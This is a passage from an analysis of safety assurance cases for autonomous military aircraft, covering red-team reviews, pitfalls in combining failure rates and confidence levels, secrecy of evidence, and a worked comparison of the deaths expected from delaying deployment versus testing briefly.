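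One remedy is to have a separate team try to defeat the case, with access to the same data as the writers and credit for every serious flaw it finds. The writers should then record every defeater (a reason to doubt the case), along with their answer if they have one. Reviewers should be suspicious of a case for a new combat aircraft that lists no unanswered defeaters. These steps help only if the official who receives the case is willing to reject it.

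Numbers can make a weak argument look strong. Suppose the software steers too close to the fighter once in 200 flights, the monitor fails once in 500 such cases, and the pilot fails to get out of the way one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in a million flights. But if a navigation error fools both the software and the monitor once in 20,000 flights, and the pilot again fails one time in ten, that error adds one collision in 200,000 flights. The true risk is about six times the original estimate, even though every number in the original calculation was correct.

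Combining degrees of confidence is also hard, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of five sub-claims, their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. They should treat the total as a rough guide and use the numbers mainly to find the assumption that matters most. In the collision example, a second source of position data would probably help more than a better monitor.

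Secrecy is a harder problem, because an enemy could use a good assurance case as a list of weaknesses. Reviewers with security clearances can read the whole case, provided the government has it. The 2024 manual tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's models, training data and safety documents. The Air Force could also publish the claim, which organisations reviewed it and whether they approved it, without giving distances or failure rates. Outsiders would then have to trust the reviewers instead of checking the evidence, so the reviewers' independence would matter even more.

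The most serious objection to the work of assurance is that delay can kill people in a war. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a car's emergency brake, notes that the York process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and a CCA could have several learned components. The Pentagon guidebook warns against letting slow guidance make the United States fall behind its adversaries. CNAS argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety rules to autonomous systems because they endanger people in different ways than crewed systems do, though this argument is weaker when a crewed fighter is flying alongside.

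To weigh the delay, suppose a force will lose ten pilots in the next six months without CCAs and six with them. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the CCAs have a serious fault, which would kill another 15 people over the same period.

| Choice | Expected deaths in six months |
|---|---|
| Wait six months for a complete case | 10 |
| Use the aircraft immediately | 9 |
| Test for two weeks, then use the aircraft if there is no fault | About 7 |

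With these numbers, using the aircraft immediately is better than waiting for a complete case, but testing for two weeks first saves about two more lives if the test reliably finds the fault. If the chance of a fault were 2% instead of 20%, immediate use would be slightly better than testing first. In a war, officials should therefore run the short tests most likely to change their decision, approve the uses that the results support, and tell commanders what nobody has tested.
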